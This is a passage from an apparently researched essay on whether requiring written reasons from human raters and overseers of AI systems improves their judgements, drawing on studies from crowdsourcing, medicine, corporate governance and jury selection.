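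They could check one version of this worry, using the 43% of the data that survived a later loss. Experienced workers did about three-quarters of the rating in both versions, so the excerpt task had not attracted more of them. Accuracy was also higher with excerpts in both groups, rising from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones. But experienced workers aren't necessarily careful, since somebody can click through hundreds of pages without reading them.

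A developer who hires raters on an open market may not care whether the rule improves labels by changing how raters work or by leading some of them to leave, because the labels are better either way. The difference matters more to a company that imposes the rule on raters it already employs. They can't easily leave for another task, so the company would get only whatever part of the improvement came from raters working differently.

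Free-text reasons have a weaker record. Kutlu and colleagues describe an image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues (2017) in which workers explained their labels only where they disagreed with others. The explanations alone did not make the labels more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) had workers justify an answer, then reconsider it after seeing an argument for the opposite one. Accuracy generally rose, but because the justifications were expensive, spending the same money on more raters worked better.

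The Chang study more closely matches a rule that applies only to deviations, and it found no benefit. I would not put much weight on the contrast, though, because the two tasks differed in other ways.

Kutlu and colleagues considered asking workers for excerpts only when they judged a page relevant. They decided against it because "not relevant" would then have been the quicker answer, and workers might have come to favour it.

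An excerpt can show that a page is relevant but not that the rest of the page is irrelevant, and some workers complained about this. A rater who prefers B because A leaves out a warning would have the same difficulty, since there is nothing in A to copy.

### Explaining a change to a forecast

Companies often let staff adjust a statistical forecast when they know about something the model leaves out, such as a coming sales promotion. People do this badly, tampering with reliable forecasts and ignoring ones that would have made a good starting point.

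Goodwin (2000) tested three ways of getting people to make better use of statistical forecasts in an experiment. One made the statistical forecast the default, so people had to ask explicitly to change it. Another required them to record a reason for changing it. The third asked them to adjust the forecast instead of giving a new figure. The first two improved both people's use of the forecasts and the accuracy of their predictions, while the third was less successful.

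This rule required reasons only for deviations, and it worked. But requiring people to request a change, without giving a reason, also worked, so part of the benefit may have come from the small obstacle rather than from the thinking that goes into a reason. Either requirement would help when people change the forecast too often. A rater who picks A because objecting is a nuisance already objects too rarely, and an obstacle would make that worse.

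### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for acute respiratory infections, even though most of these infections are caused by viruses, which antibiotics don't treat. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for a large American trial, points out that teaching doctors the guidelines won't help much if they already know them. The researchers wanted to test whether social pressure would work better.

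*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) describes an initial pilot. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, the software summarised the relevant guideline and asked for a free-text justification. The justification went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. Clinicians who left the box empty could still prescribe, but the record would then include a note that they had given no justification. Cancelling the order removed the request. The prompt did not appear if the patient had a chronic condition, such as heart failure, that put them outside the guidelines.

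The pilot involved 28 clinicians at one clinic in Chicago, and half of them got the prompt. The prompt had no detectable effect. The odds of an inappropriate prescription were 0.98 times as high with it as without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have halved the odds or doubled them.

One reason for this vagueness is that inappropriate prescribing fell throughout the clinic, from 24.7% of the relevant visits in the year before the trial to 5.2% (46 of 889) during it. That left few inappropriate prescriptions for the prompt to prevent. The rate fell even among the four clinicians who received no intervention. All the participants had completed a lesson on the guidelines and knew they were in a study, and those without the prompt worked alongside colleagues who had it.

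Clinicians could also have kept prescribing antibiotics as before and hidden it by recording a diagnosis for which antibiotics are acceptable. Persell and colleagues looked for such a shift in diagnoses and found no sign of one.

The larger trial, reported in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016), avoided some of these problems. It assigned interventions to whole practices, so colleagues in the same building got the same ones. It covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell by about 7 percentage points more with the justification prompt than without it.

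A prompt that discourages prescribing might also deter doctors from giving antibiotics to patients who need them. The trial therefore counted patients who came back with a possible bacterial infection after leaving without a prescription. Such visits were rare in every group, but more common in practices that combined the prompt with rankings against colleagues than in the control practices. This hints at possible harm in that group but doesn't show that the prompt caused it.

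In *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) measured inappropriate antibiotic prescribing again a year after the interventions had stopped. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that the rate had risen from 6.1% to 10.2% in practices that had used the justification prompt and fallen from about 14% to 12% in control practices, which narrowed the gap from roughly 8 points to about 2. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that by then only the clinicians who had received comparisons with top-performing colleagues were still doing significantly better than the controls.

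The prompt seems to have worked mainly while it was in place, either as a reminder or because doctors preferred cancelling the order to explaining it in front of colleagues. If writing justifications had changed what doctors thought about antibiotics, more of the effect should have lasted. Trials in children also support accountability in general. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* found that accountability and feedback reduced prescribing more consistently than other measures did, but it did not single out written reasons.

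This result may not fully carry over to AI oversight. The trial counted prescriptions for illnesses that antibiotics don't treat, so nearly every deviation it prevented was a bad one, and anything that discouraged deviations would have looked like a success. In the fever medicine example, the instruction is wrong, so a prompt that reminded the rater of it and asked them to justify choosing B would push them towards the overdose.

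### Students who had to justify accepting or rejecting AI advice

An experiment can show whether a justification rule discourages bad deviations more than good ones only if some of the machine's advice deserves rejection and some doesn't. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran such an experiment in a university data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and then received eight suggestions for improving it from the language model GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed: one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misread what the results would mean, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit the document.

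The main comparison involved 129 students. All accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| Suggestions accepted | No reasons | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could easily be chance. The fall in acceptance of flawed ones was not, and it appeared for all four flaws. Each student saw as many flawed suggestions as sound ones, and the share of rejections that were of flawed suggestions rose from about 65% without reasons to about 81% with them. Students overrode the AI more often and were right more often when they did, the opposite of the pattern Green found in government.

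Clicking on each suggestion separately did not have this effect. Among students who clicked on each one without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of a third group who could accept the whole list at once. Among those who had to give reasons, 16% accepted all eight, but the difference between 31% and 16% fell just short of statistical significance. This seems to conflict with Goodwin's finding that an extra request was enough, but Goodwin's forecasters had to make the request only when they departed from the machine, while these students had to click either way.

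Tao and colleagues can't say why the reasons helped. Among students who did not simply accept every suggestion, those who had to write reasons took a median of 297 seconds over their decisions, compared with 121 seconds for those who didn't. The extra time alone might have produced the improvement. Being asked for a reason might also have made students suspicious, but general suspicion should have led them to reject more of the sound suggestions too, and it didn't.

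The setting was artificial in some ways. Half the suggestions were bad, far more than a current model would normally produce, and the exercise did not count towards a grade. Nobody checked whether the final proposals were better. Still, this study is better evidence about overseers than the antibiotic trials, because it counts mistaken approvals as well as mistaken refusals. Like the simulated-flight experiment of 2000, it supports a rule that covers approvals as well as overrides.

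### What readers could learn from the reasons

The students' reasons were much weaker than their decisions. Among those who rejected the invented theory, 24 wrote that it contradicted their proposal or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of these gave no other reason. Only 14 of the rejections mentioned that the theory might be wrong or made up. A reviewer who accepted only reasons that identified the real flaw would have turned down those 18 students, though all of them had chosen correctly. The reasons did reveal a mistake that could lead these students to reject good advice another time, but they were a poor guide to whether this rejection was correct.

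Excerpts were more helpful to a reader. In a further version of the web-page experiment, Kutlu and colleagues showed a second worker the page with the first worker's rating and excerpt, and asked them to confirm or correct the rating. One rater and one reviewer reached 85% accuracy, about the same as five raters working without excerpts. With four reviewers, accuracy was 96%. By the researchers' count, reviewers corrected 82% of the first raters' mistakes and introduced none of their own. It is hard to say how much the excerpts contributed, because no reviewers saw a rating without one.

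Some corrections did depend on the excerpt. One worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, then pasted in a passage about dogs that needed new homes, and the reviewer saw that the rating was a slip. A reviewer would notice the same kind of error if a confused rater quoted the table of doses but clicked the wrong column.

Reasons can also show that the person who deviated was right. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, collected about 25,000 more ratings with excerpts and examined cases where workers disagreed with the official assessors. Many of the workers' judgements seemed valid, and in many cases the assessor had made the error. In an earlier pilot, the workers and one of the researchers agreed with each other but not with the official judgements, and nobody could work out why because the official assessors had left no reasons.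 The team eventually gave up on that set of judgements.

These were honest disagreements about web pages, and the researchers who sorted them had time to study each case. Software has sorted reasons less reliably. Kutlu and colleagues discarded ratings whose excerpts had little in common with those other raters gave for the same page. This raised the accuracy of five raters from 92% to 96% in their main experiment, but the same kind of filter lowered accuracy in the 2018 study.

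Even where it works, such a filter risks removing objections. If four raters quote the neat layout of table A and the fifth quotes the dose, the software discards the fifth excerpt as unusual, though it is the only important warning. Using the same measure to flag unusual reasons for somebody to read would be safer.

### Companies that comply or explain

Britain's corporate governance code offers evidence from outside the laboratory. A listed company must either follow the code's provisions, such as those on independent directors, or explain publicly why it has not. No official has to approve the explanation, and shareholders judge it for themselves.

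Sridhar Arcot and Valentina Bruno, in *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), studied 245 non-financial British companies between 1998 and 2004. Companies that departed from the corporate governance code and gave good reasons specific to their circumstances outperformed the others, including those that complied in full. Many other departures came with stock wording or no explanation. If this pattern holds generally, a specific explanation helps distinguish a sensible departure from a careless one.

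The finding need not mean that the explanation itself told investors much. A successful company may find it easier to defend an unusual board, and a well-run one may write its annual report more carefully. Companies are also easier to judge than raters because they sign their explanations, publish accounts every year and have owners with money at stake. An investor who doubts an explanation can wait and see how the company does, but a developer may never find out how a single label affected a model.

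### Training AI on people's reasons

AI developers could also train models on written reasons. The chip maker NVIDIA has published two large datasets of human preferences that include a written justification for every choice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used the first to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then used a test called RewardBench to measure how often each reward model gave the better of two answers a higher score.

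| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 84.0 |
| Full written justifications | 88.1 |
| Only which answer people preferred, in the same format | 90.0 |
| Ratings of how helpful each answer was | 93.0 |

The model trained on ratings gave each answer a score, whereas the one trained on justifications had to compare two answers and write an explanation first, which Wang and colleagues think is harder. The third row is therefore the fairer comparison, and there too the written reasons made the result slightly worse. They suggest that the model could work out why one answer was better more effectively on its own than by learning from people's explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 examples, written with little guidance on form, and that a different collection might give a different result.

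Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe the second collection in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). It has 40,476 examples, with a justification of 10 to 50 words for each choice. Reward models that wrote a critique before giving a score did somewhat better than conventional ones, at 84.2% against 82.4% on one test and 75.1% against 73.7% on another. But these models wrote the critiques themselves and started from a different base model than the conventional ones, so the gain is not evidence that the human reasons were useful.

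Neither project compared annotators who wrote reasons with annotators who didn't, so we can't tell from them whether writing reasons improved the choices. Both teams collected at least three judgements on most pairs and kept the three that agreed most closely. This made the data more consistent, but it dropped dissenting judgements whatever reasons came with them. In the second project, a single annotator who declared both answers invalid could remove the pair from the collection. That rule resembles the "I object" button, but it was meant to clean the data rather than to find out what had alarmed the annotator.

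### How better work can make screening easier

Even if a rule requiring written reasons doesn't make those reasons easier to judge, it can help a reviewer by reducing the number of mistakes to read through. In the web-page experiment, a single rater's errors fell from 35 in 100 to 20 in 100, a drop of 43%. If errors and low effort fell by as much in the invented example of 1,000 deviations, the 900 cases they account for would fall to about 514. The 90 principled objections would make up 15% of all deviations instead of 9%.

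With the same pass rates, the reviewer would accept 199 justifications, and 72 of them would be objections, or 36%, up from 25%. The reviewer would also read 614 cases instead of 1,000.

All of this assumes that objectors keep objecting. This is more plausible if everyone has to write something with every judgement, as the web-page raters and the students did, because not objecting then saves no effort. Under a rule like the one in the antibiotic trials, some of the deviations that disappear might be objections. If a third of the objectors gave up, the share of objections among accepted cases would drop back to 27%, and the reviewer would lose nearly all the benefit. The saboteurs would have no reason to give up, so the odds of objection to sabotage among accepted cases would fall from 10.3:1 to 6.9:1.

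## How written reasons become empty or false

Trials of written reasons usually take place under good conditions, with researchers paying attention and a limited number of decisions to explain. Many hospitals, by contrast, ask for a reason every time a doctor overrides a computer's warning about a prescription, so their records show what people write once the request has become routine.

### Empty boxes

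In May 2015 two hospitals in Riyadh switched to prescribing software that warned doctors about problems such as allergies, interacting drugs and duplicate prescriptions. Doctors who overrode a warning had to choose from a menu of reasons and then saw a box for free text. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted what the doctors entered from June 2015 to December 2017.

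Doctors overrode 4.2 million warnings, or 95% of the total. For 37.7% of the overrides, they chose the menu option "no overridden reason selected". For another 43.4%, they chose "physician approved override", which restates the override without explaining it. They typed their own text for only 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Most of these doctors probably had nothing to hide. Nearly 80% of the warnings were about duplicate drugs, and a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make up nine milligrams of warfarin could set off several of them. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides across the different kinds of warning and judged 79% appropriate. They approved only 16 of the 37 overrides of "new drug allergy" warnings, so explanations would have been useful there. But the staff were overriding about 4,500 warnings a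 day, and they understandably treated the menu as one more obstacle.

An empty box is therefore weak evidence against the person who left it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar result in American primary care. For 80 of the overrides in the study, prescribers chose "other" and left the text box blank. A pharmacist who read the patients' records found a possible reason for 70 of these, often that the patient had been on both drugs before. The records can't show that the prescriber had this reason in mind. Still, a reviewer who took silence to mean that no good reason existed, as buyers do in the models of Grossman and Milgrom, would have been wrong about most of these overrides.

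Requiring people to fill in the box would mostly produce more entries like "CCCC". It would be better to ask about only a random sample of deviations and have someone examine each one properly. The pharmacists learned more from 307 overrides than anyone could from 4.2 million menu choices. A random sample of about 300 estimates a percentage to within roughly six points, however many deviations there are. Such an audit can show which prompts are pointless, so that the developer of an AI agent can remove them before users stop reading the rest. It is a poor way to find saboteurs, though, because if 1% of deviations were sabotage, as in the invented example of 1,000 deviations, a sample of 300 would contain only about three of the ten cases.

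### Promises that nobody kept

Slight and colleagues studied 36 practices where software warned about drug combinations likely to cause serious injury, and prescribers could override a warning only by choosing a reason. The researchers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides appropriate.

In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended". In only 43 of these cases (35.5%) did the patient's record show that the recommended test was ordered in time (within three days for methotrexate, for example, and two weeks for digoxin). Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. Claims about the past were more reliable. When prescribers said the patient had already tolerated the combination, the record supported this in 63 of 78 cases.

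The prescribers who failed to monitor their patients may have chosen "will monitor" sincerely and then forgotten. The sample consisted of the heaviest overriders, and other prescribers may keep their promises more often. But *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, found that "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before" were the reasons prescribers gave most often for overriding alerts.

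Some required entries are much more accurate. A medical centre in Chicago made clinicians state what infection they were treating whenever they prescribed an antibiotic to an outpatient. Papanikolla, Bursua and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field*, compared a random sample of 350 entries with the notes from the same visits. The two matched in 324 cases (92.5%). Sixteen entries (4.6%) were wrong, and in the other ten (2.9%) the clinician had typed the right infection under "other" although the menu offered it. In half of the wrong entries, clinicians had confused "genital tract infection" with "urinary tract infection", so the centre reworded the menu. Earlier studies of inpatients had found match rates of 74% to 97%.

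Clinicians probably filled in this field accurately because they already knew the answer and had to write it in their notes anyway. The field appeared with every antibiotic prescription, so being asked to fill it in didn't suggest that they had done something questionable, and they risked nothing by telling the truth. A rater who must explain a disputed label is in a less comfortable position. The result is also better evidence that the entries matched the notes than that the entries were true, because the same clinician would normally write both. Someone who wanted to hide an unnecessary prescription could record the same false infection in both places.

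The best remedy for broken promises is to check whether people keep them. Software that knows which test a patient needs, and by when, could remind the prescriber shortly before the deadline and tell a colleague if the test isn't done in time. Reminders also help people who meant to keep their promise but forgot. If an accountant lets an AI agent make an odd payment and writes "will confirm with the supplier", software could keep that item open until the accountant records the call.

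Such checks work only for reasons that mention something that can be confirmed from records. If the checks become a nuisance, people may switch to reasons that contain nothing to check, such as "clinical judgement", which doctors in Riyadh chose more than 230,000 times.

### Acceptable reasons that hide the real one

A reason can also be true and still conceal why someone acted. The best evidence comes from jury selection in American courts, where lawyers may use peremptory challenges to remove a limited number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not use these challenges to exclude people because of their race. If a challenge looks suspicious, the lawyer must give a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in the same case (quoted by the UNC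 School of Government) that any prosecutor could easily produce such a reason and that judges were poorly placed to question it.

Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested the rule's assumptions on college students, law students and practising lawyers. Participants played a prosecutor who had to use their last challenge on one of two prospective jurors. The first was familiar with police misconduct, and the second was sceptical about statistics, which mattered because the case relied on DNA evidence. Some participants read that the first juror was Black and the second white, and others read the reverse. Morrison reports the results in *Negotiating peremptory challenges*.

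| Prospective juror | Removed when Black | Removed when white |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar with police misconduct | 77% | 53% |
| Sceptical about statistics | 47% | 23% |

Changing the jurors' races shifted the choices of at least 24% of participants. Yet 96% gave one juror's familiarity with misconduct or the other's doubts about statistics as their most important reason. So at least 20% must have given a race-neutral main reason for a choice they would have reversed if the jurors' races had been swapped.

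A judge could not have caught these participants by checking their facts, because the jurors really did have the traits the participants mentioned. Checking facts would also fail to catch the random clicker and the saboteur who cite A's dangerous dose, because the dose really is dangerous.

Telling people which reasons are forbidden may not stop them from acting on those reasons. In *Bias in jury selection* (Norton, Sommers and Brauner, 2007), participants removed women more often than men and justified this with information unrelated to gender. When the researchers told participants not to consider gender, the bias remained and the justifications became more elaborate. A reviewer who treats detail as a sign of honesty could find those justifications more convincing.

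Sommers and Norton thought that people who write such explanations might be deceiving others or themselves. In remarks quoted in *Racial Bias in Jury Selection is Common Yet Denied, Study Finds* (2007), they say that people can explain their behaviour convincingly without knowing what influenced it, and that lawyers who deliberately consider race are unlikely to admit it. Their experiment can't show how many participants were deceiving others and how many were deceiving themselves.

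Court cases give clear examples of deliberate deception. TalksOnLaw's *Ethics and Batson* summarises *Foster v. Chatman*, in which prosecutors removed four Black jurors and gave race-neutral reasons. The defendant later obtained their notes, in which they had highlighted the name of each Black prospective juror and marked it "B". The Supreme Court found purposeful discrimination against two of the jurors. A lawyer has a motive to conceal a discriminatory reason, because admitting it means losing the challenge.

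Self-deception is harder to document because it leaves no such notes. The federal judge Mark Bennett took an online test of unconscious racial bias, confident of passing, and was disturbed by the result. In *Unraveling the Gordian Knot of Implicit Bias in Jury Selection* (2010), he acknowledges that critics dispute the test's validity but argues from a wider range of studies that people often act on biases they sincerely reject. He fears that the *Batson* procedure lends trials a "false veneer of racial neutrality". Such a rule could be worse than no rule, since the biased decision now comes with a judge's approval.

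The difference between lying and self-deception matters for overseers too. A rater might prefer answers that match their politics and honestly believe those answers are clearer. Questions designed to catch liars won't expose this rater, who is sincere. Showing them the pattern in their labels might change how they work, but it probably wouldn't change how a saboteur works.

People can also learn which reasons succeed. One court, in an opinion reproduced by New Jersey Courts, called the *Batson* process a "charade" and joked that new prosecutors must receive a manual of "20 Time-Tested Race-Neutral Explanations". Its examples, all from real cases, included that a juror was too old, too young, single or divorced. Raters who compare notes on which justifications reviewers accept could build a similar list.

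### Comparing one person's reasons across many cases

The most promising remedy for acceptable but misleading reasons is to check whether the person giving them applies them consistently. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), prosecutors removed 10 of the 11 Black people in the jury pool. According to *It's Still about Race*, a side-by-side comparison of the prospective jurors' answers showed that the prosecutors kept white jurors they could have removed for similar reasons.

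California has since built this comparison into its law. The California Legislature's *CA AB3070*, enacted in 2020, says that requiring proof of intentional bias had made the old procedure ineffective. Under the new law, a judge can reject a challenge without deciding whether the lawyer lied. *New rules make peremptory challenges trickier (and pricier)* (Foiles, 2025) quotes a provision that presumes a reason invalid if it applied equally to a prospective juror from another group whom the same lawyer kept. Advocate Magazine's *The new California law on peremptory challenges* adds that judges may consider whether the record supports the reason and whether the lawyer or their office has disproportionately challenged a particular group in the past.

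California's courts also check the facts behind a lawyer's stated reason for removing a juror. In a case published by California Courts, the prosecution defended a challenge by citing the juror's "lack of life experience", which is not on the list of suspect reasons. The court examined the facts behind that phrase and found that they were on the list. In July 2026 the state's Supreme Court dealt with reasons based on a juror's behaviour, such as failing to make eye contact. According to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court interprets Justice Liu-influenced statute to prevent discriminatory jury selection* (2026), the judge must confirm that the behaviour occurred, and the lawyer must explain why it matters to the case.

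A developer can make similar comparisons more easily than a court, because raters make far more decisions than lawyers. In Sommers and Norton's experiment, participants removed the Black juror 62% of the time, averaged over the two jurors, when 50% would have indicated no bias. Detecting an equally strong preference in one person takes about 130 decisions, if the test is to catch four in five biased people and wrongly flag one in twenty unbiased ones. A rater may judge that many pairs in a week, which is more than the number of comparable challenges any lawyer makes in a trial.

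The developer could also copy the experiment's design. If a rater says they chose an answer because it was clearer, the software could later show them pairs in which the less clear answer has the political slant they seem to favour. A rater who really cares about clarity should still choose the clearer answer.

This method requires the developer to guess what the hidden motive might be. It also produces false alarms. A test that wrongly flags one in twenty unbiased raters would flag 20 out of 400. A flag should lead to a closer look at the rater's work before any penalty. The method is weakest against a saboteur who deviates on only a few important pairs, because there is little to compare.

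### Fluent reasons at no cost

Until recently, a long and sensible explanation was some evidence that its author had thought about the task. It is weaker evidence now, because anyone can use a language model to produce one in seconds.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 said they had seen text written by language models. Some of the other 56 may have missed it, since researchers with more than five years' experience reported it more often (60%). But people who worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in the survey.

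The survey cites two estimates of how many workers use language models. It gives the first as 30–40%, but its source, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used them on a task that involved summarising text. The second comes from a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used language models for open-ended questions.

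In more recent data, suspected language-model use varied widely with where people were recruited. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, recording keystrokes and pasted text. They suspected, but could not confirm, language-model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. None of the studies asked people to justify a rating, but explaining a choice in a text box is the sort of task that workers in these studies handed to a model.

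Language models sharply reduce *f*, the cost of a fake in the earlier formula. If a model cuts that cost to 0.2 cents in the example of the 5-cent payment, honesty is the better choice only if the rater expects a fake to lose the payment at least 76% of the time. A model can also reduce the cost of honest work by tidying up the rater's sentence, but the rater still has to read both answers.

Evidence from hiring suggests that readers notice when good writing becomes easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for short jobs by writing a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave some of them a tool that wrote a letter to fit the job, and employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer contacted the worker then fell by 52%. Letters written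 without the tool also became less useful to the workers who wrote them. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores.

Galdin (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often than before language models, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

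Reviewers of justifications may respond as those employers did. They would then give a rater less credit for a careful objection worked out alone, and rely more on the rater's past record. That is sensible for raters who have produced thousands of labels, but a newcomer who spots a real overdose has no record for reviewers to rely on.

### What still works when a model can write the reason

Requiring an excerpt made raters much more accurate in the 2016 web-page experiment. But a language model can now find a suitable line in either answer, so an excerpt is no longer good evidence that the rater read anything. It can still help the reviewer. If the rater copies the table row containing the dose, a pharmacist can check it at once, even if a language model selected it.

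Developers can try to keep overseers from using language models to write their reasons. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that asking workers not to use the models and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved use from about 30%. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and detected no use. On Mechanical Turk, however, disabling copy and paste lowered the quality of the data.

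Records of typing and pasting seem more useful than style for detecting reasons written by a model. Xu and Malkin found pasted text a relatively reliable sign, and they cite research in which human readers did only slightly better than chance. But a rater can get around the check by retyping a model's answer from a phone. The records also don't show whether a rater had a model invent the reason or only correct their English. An outright ban on using models would be hard on raters who write in a second language, whose honest objections already risk sounding false because the wording is awkward.

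A short interview is harder to fake. A reviewer could call the rater soon after a deviation and ask what they noticed first, what they checked and what would have changed their mind. A rater who never read the two answers would struggle to respond, particularly aloud and without time to consult a model. The best evidence for this is the experiment in which interviewers scored accounts for detail, although the people they questioned were describing events, not ratings, and had no language model to help them.

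Interviewers would have to call quickly, because an honest rater may not remember one pair out of hundreds by the next day. Interviews also take a lot of time. At five minutes each, covering 1,000 deviations would take 83 hours, while covering a random one in twenty would take about four. A saboteur who has studied the answers should handle the questions easily, so interviews are better at exposing low effort than sabotage.

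Random checks can also deter people who are never checked. If failing an audit costs a rater a $2 bonus instead of a single 5-cent payment, the share of cases the developer must audit falls from the 76% calculated earlier to 1.9%. This assumes the auditor recognises every fake. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the developer must audit twice as many cases.

Large penalties are dangerous when the evidence is weak. Of the 44 researchers in the survey who had seen text from language models, 38.6% had rejected workers' submissions and the same share had blocked workers, although Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that such text cannot yet be detected reliably. Withholding a bonus would be justified if a log showed that a rater never opened the answers, but not if a reviewer only felt that a sentence sounded artificial.

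### How arguments sway the people who read them

A false reason can do further damage by changing the reviewer's mind about the case itself. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 questions from two tests of common sense and selected the right answer and one wrong answer to each. The language model GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People recruited through Prolific then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). These were the average ratings for the 50 questions about social situations.

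| Argument shown | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| For the answer | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Against the answer | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Arguments in favour of wrong answers raised their ratings by almost half a point, and arguments against right answers lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. The changes were similar for the 50 general-knowledge questions, at about 0.5 and 1.1 points. Even arguments in favour of a right answer made it seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may start to doubt that it is more than plausible.

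A rater who justifies a deviation will often praise the chosen answer and criticise the other one. On the social questions, a wrong answer with an argument in its favour scored slightly higher than a right answer with an argument against it (2.81 to 2.72). People rated each answer separately rather than choosing between them, and the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. Even so, the shifts in ratings are large for questions on which ordinary adults should be hard to mislead, and most reviewers of AI systems will face subjects they know less well.

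Replacing the reviewer with a language model would not have solved the problem. Arguments for wrong answers raised the ratings given by the 17 models tested by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, roughly twice as much as they raised people's ratings. Those models are from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to persuade.

Giving the reviewer an opposing argument helps only partly. When people saw both arguments, wrong answers gained almost nothing, but right answers still lost about 0.7 points. A simpler precaution is for the reviewer to compare A and B and record a judgement before reading the rater's reason. If the reason then changes the reviewer's mind, they can say what they had missed. In the fever medicine case, that would be a number they can look up. In the case of the rater who objects to flattering answers, there may be nothing to look up, and the reviewer will have to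 decide how far to trust an argument that a model could have written equally well for the other side.

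## How the duty to write reasons deters real concerns

If a rater notices that A's dose is dangerous but decides that objecting isn't worth the trouble, they will label as instructed, and no reviewer will see a warning.

A duty to write reasons can discourage an honest overseer from raising real concerns in three ways. Writing takes time, which matters to someone who earns a few cents per label. It also attaches the overseer's name to the complaint, so the overseer risks blame from a manager who dislikes delays, or embarrassment if the objection turns out to be wrong. And the overseer has to put the doubt into words, which is easy when an AI recommends an excessive dose but hard when its answer only seems manipulative.

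### Why agreeing becomes the cheapest choice

Hospital prescribing software prompts doctors for a reason when they override a warning, but not when they follow it. The EDPS likewise suggests that overseers might have to explain rejecting a system's output, but doesn't suggest the same for accepting one. Under rules like these, people who agree with the system avoid all three burdens.

Suppose a rater earns $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute, and would give up $1 to stop a harmful answer from being rewarded. The platform asks for a reason only when a rater objects. These invented figures illustrate what an objection would cost the rater in two cases.

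| Cost of objecting | Dangerous dose | Answer that flatters a lonely user |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes of writing | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| A 5% risk of losing a $10 bonus | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| An extra minute finding the words | None | 20 cents |
| Total | 90 cents | $1.10 |

The rater will object to the dose only if they are more than 90% sure it is dangerous, and they will never object to the flattery, even if they are certain it does harm. Yet the developer would want to hear about a possibly fatal dose on a much weaker suspicion. If the platform required two minutes of writing for every label, agreeing would also cost the rater 40 cents, and they would object to the dose at 50% confidence and to the flattery at 70%.

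Overseers can also face more blame for overriding a system than for following it. The EDPS warns that they may hesitate to override because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system's recommendation later proves correct. An overseer who follows a bad recommendation can at least blame the system. Some of the managers who discouraged overrides at Polish job centres were themselves worried about scrutiny from higher authorities.

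It is hard to tell from agreement rates alone how much the duty to write reasons deters overseers from disagreeing. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers may have been reluctant to disagree, or the recommendations may have been so good that officers rarely had reason to.

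### Judges who write when they disagree

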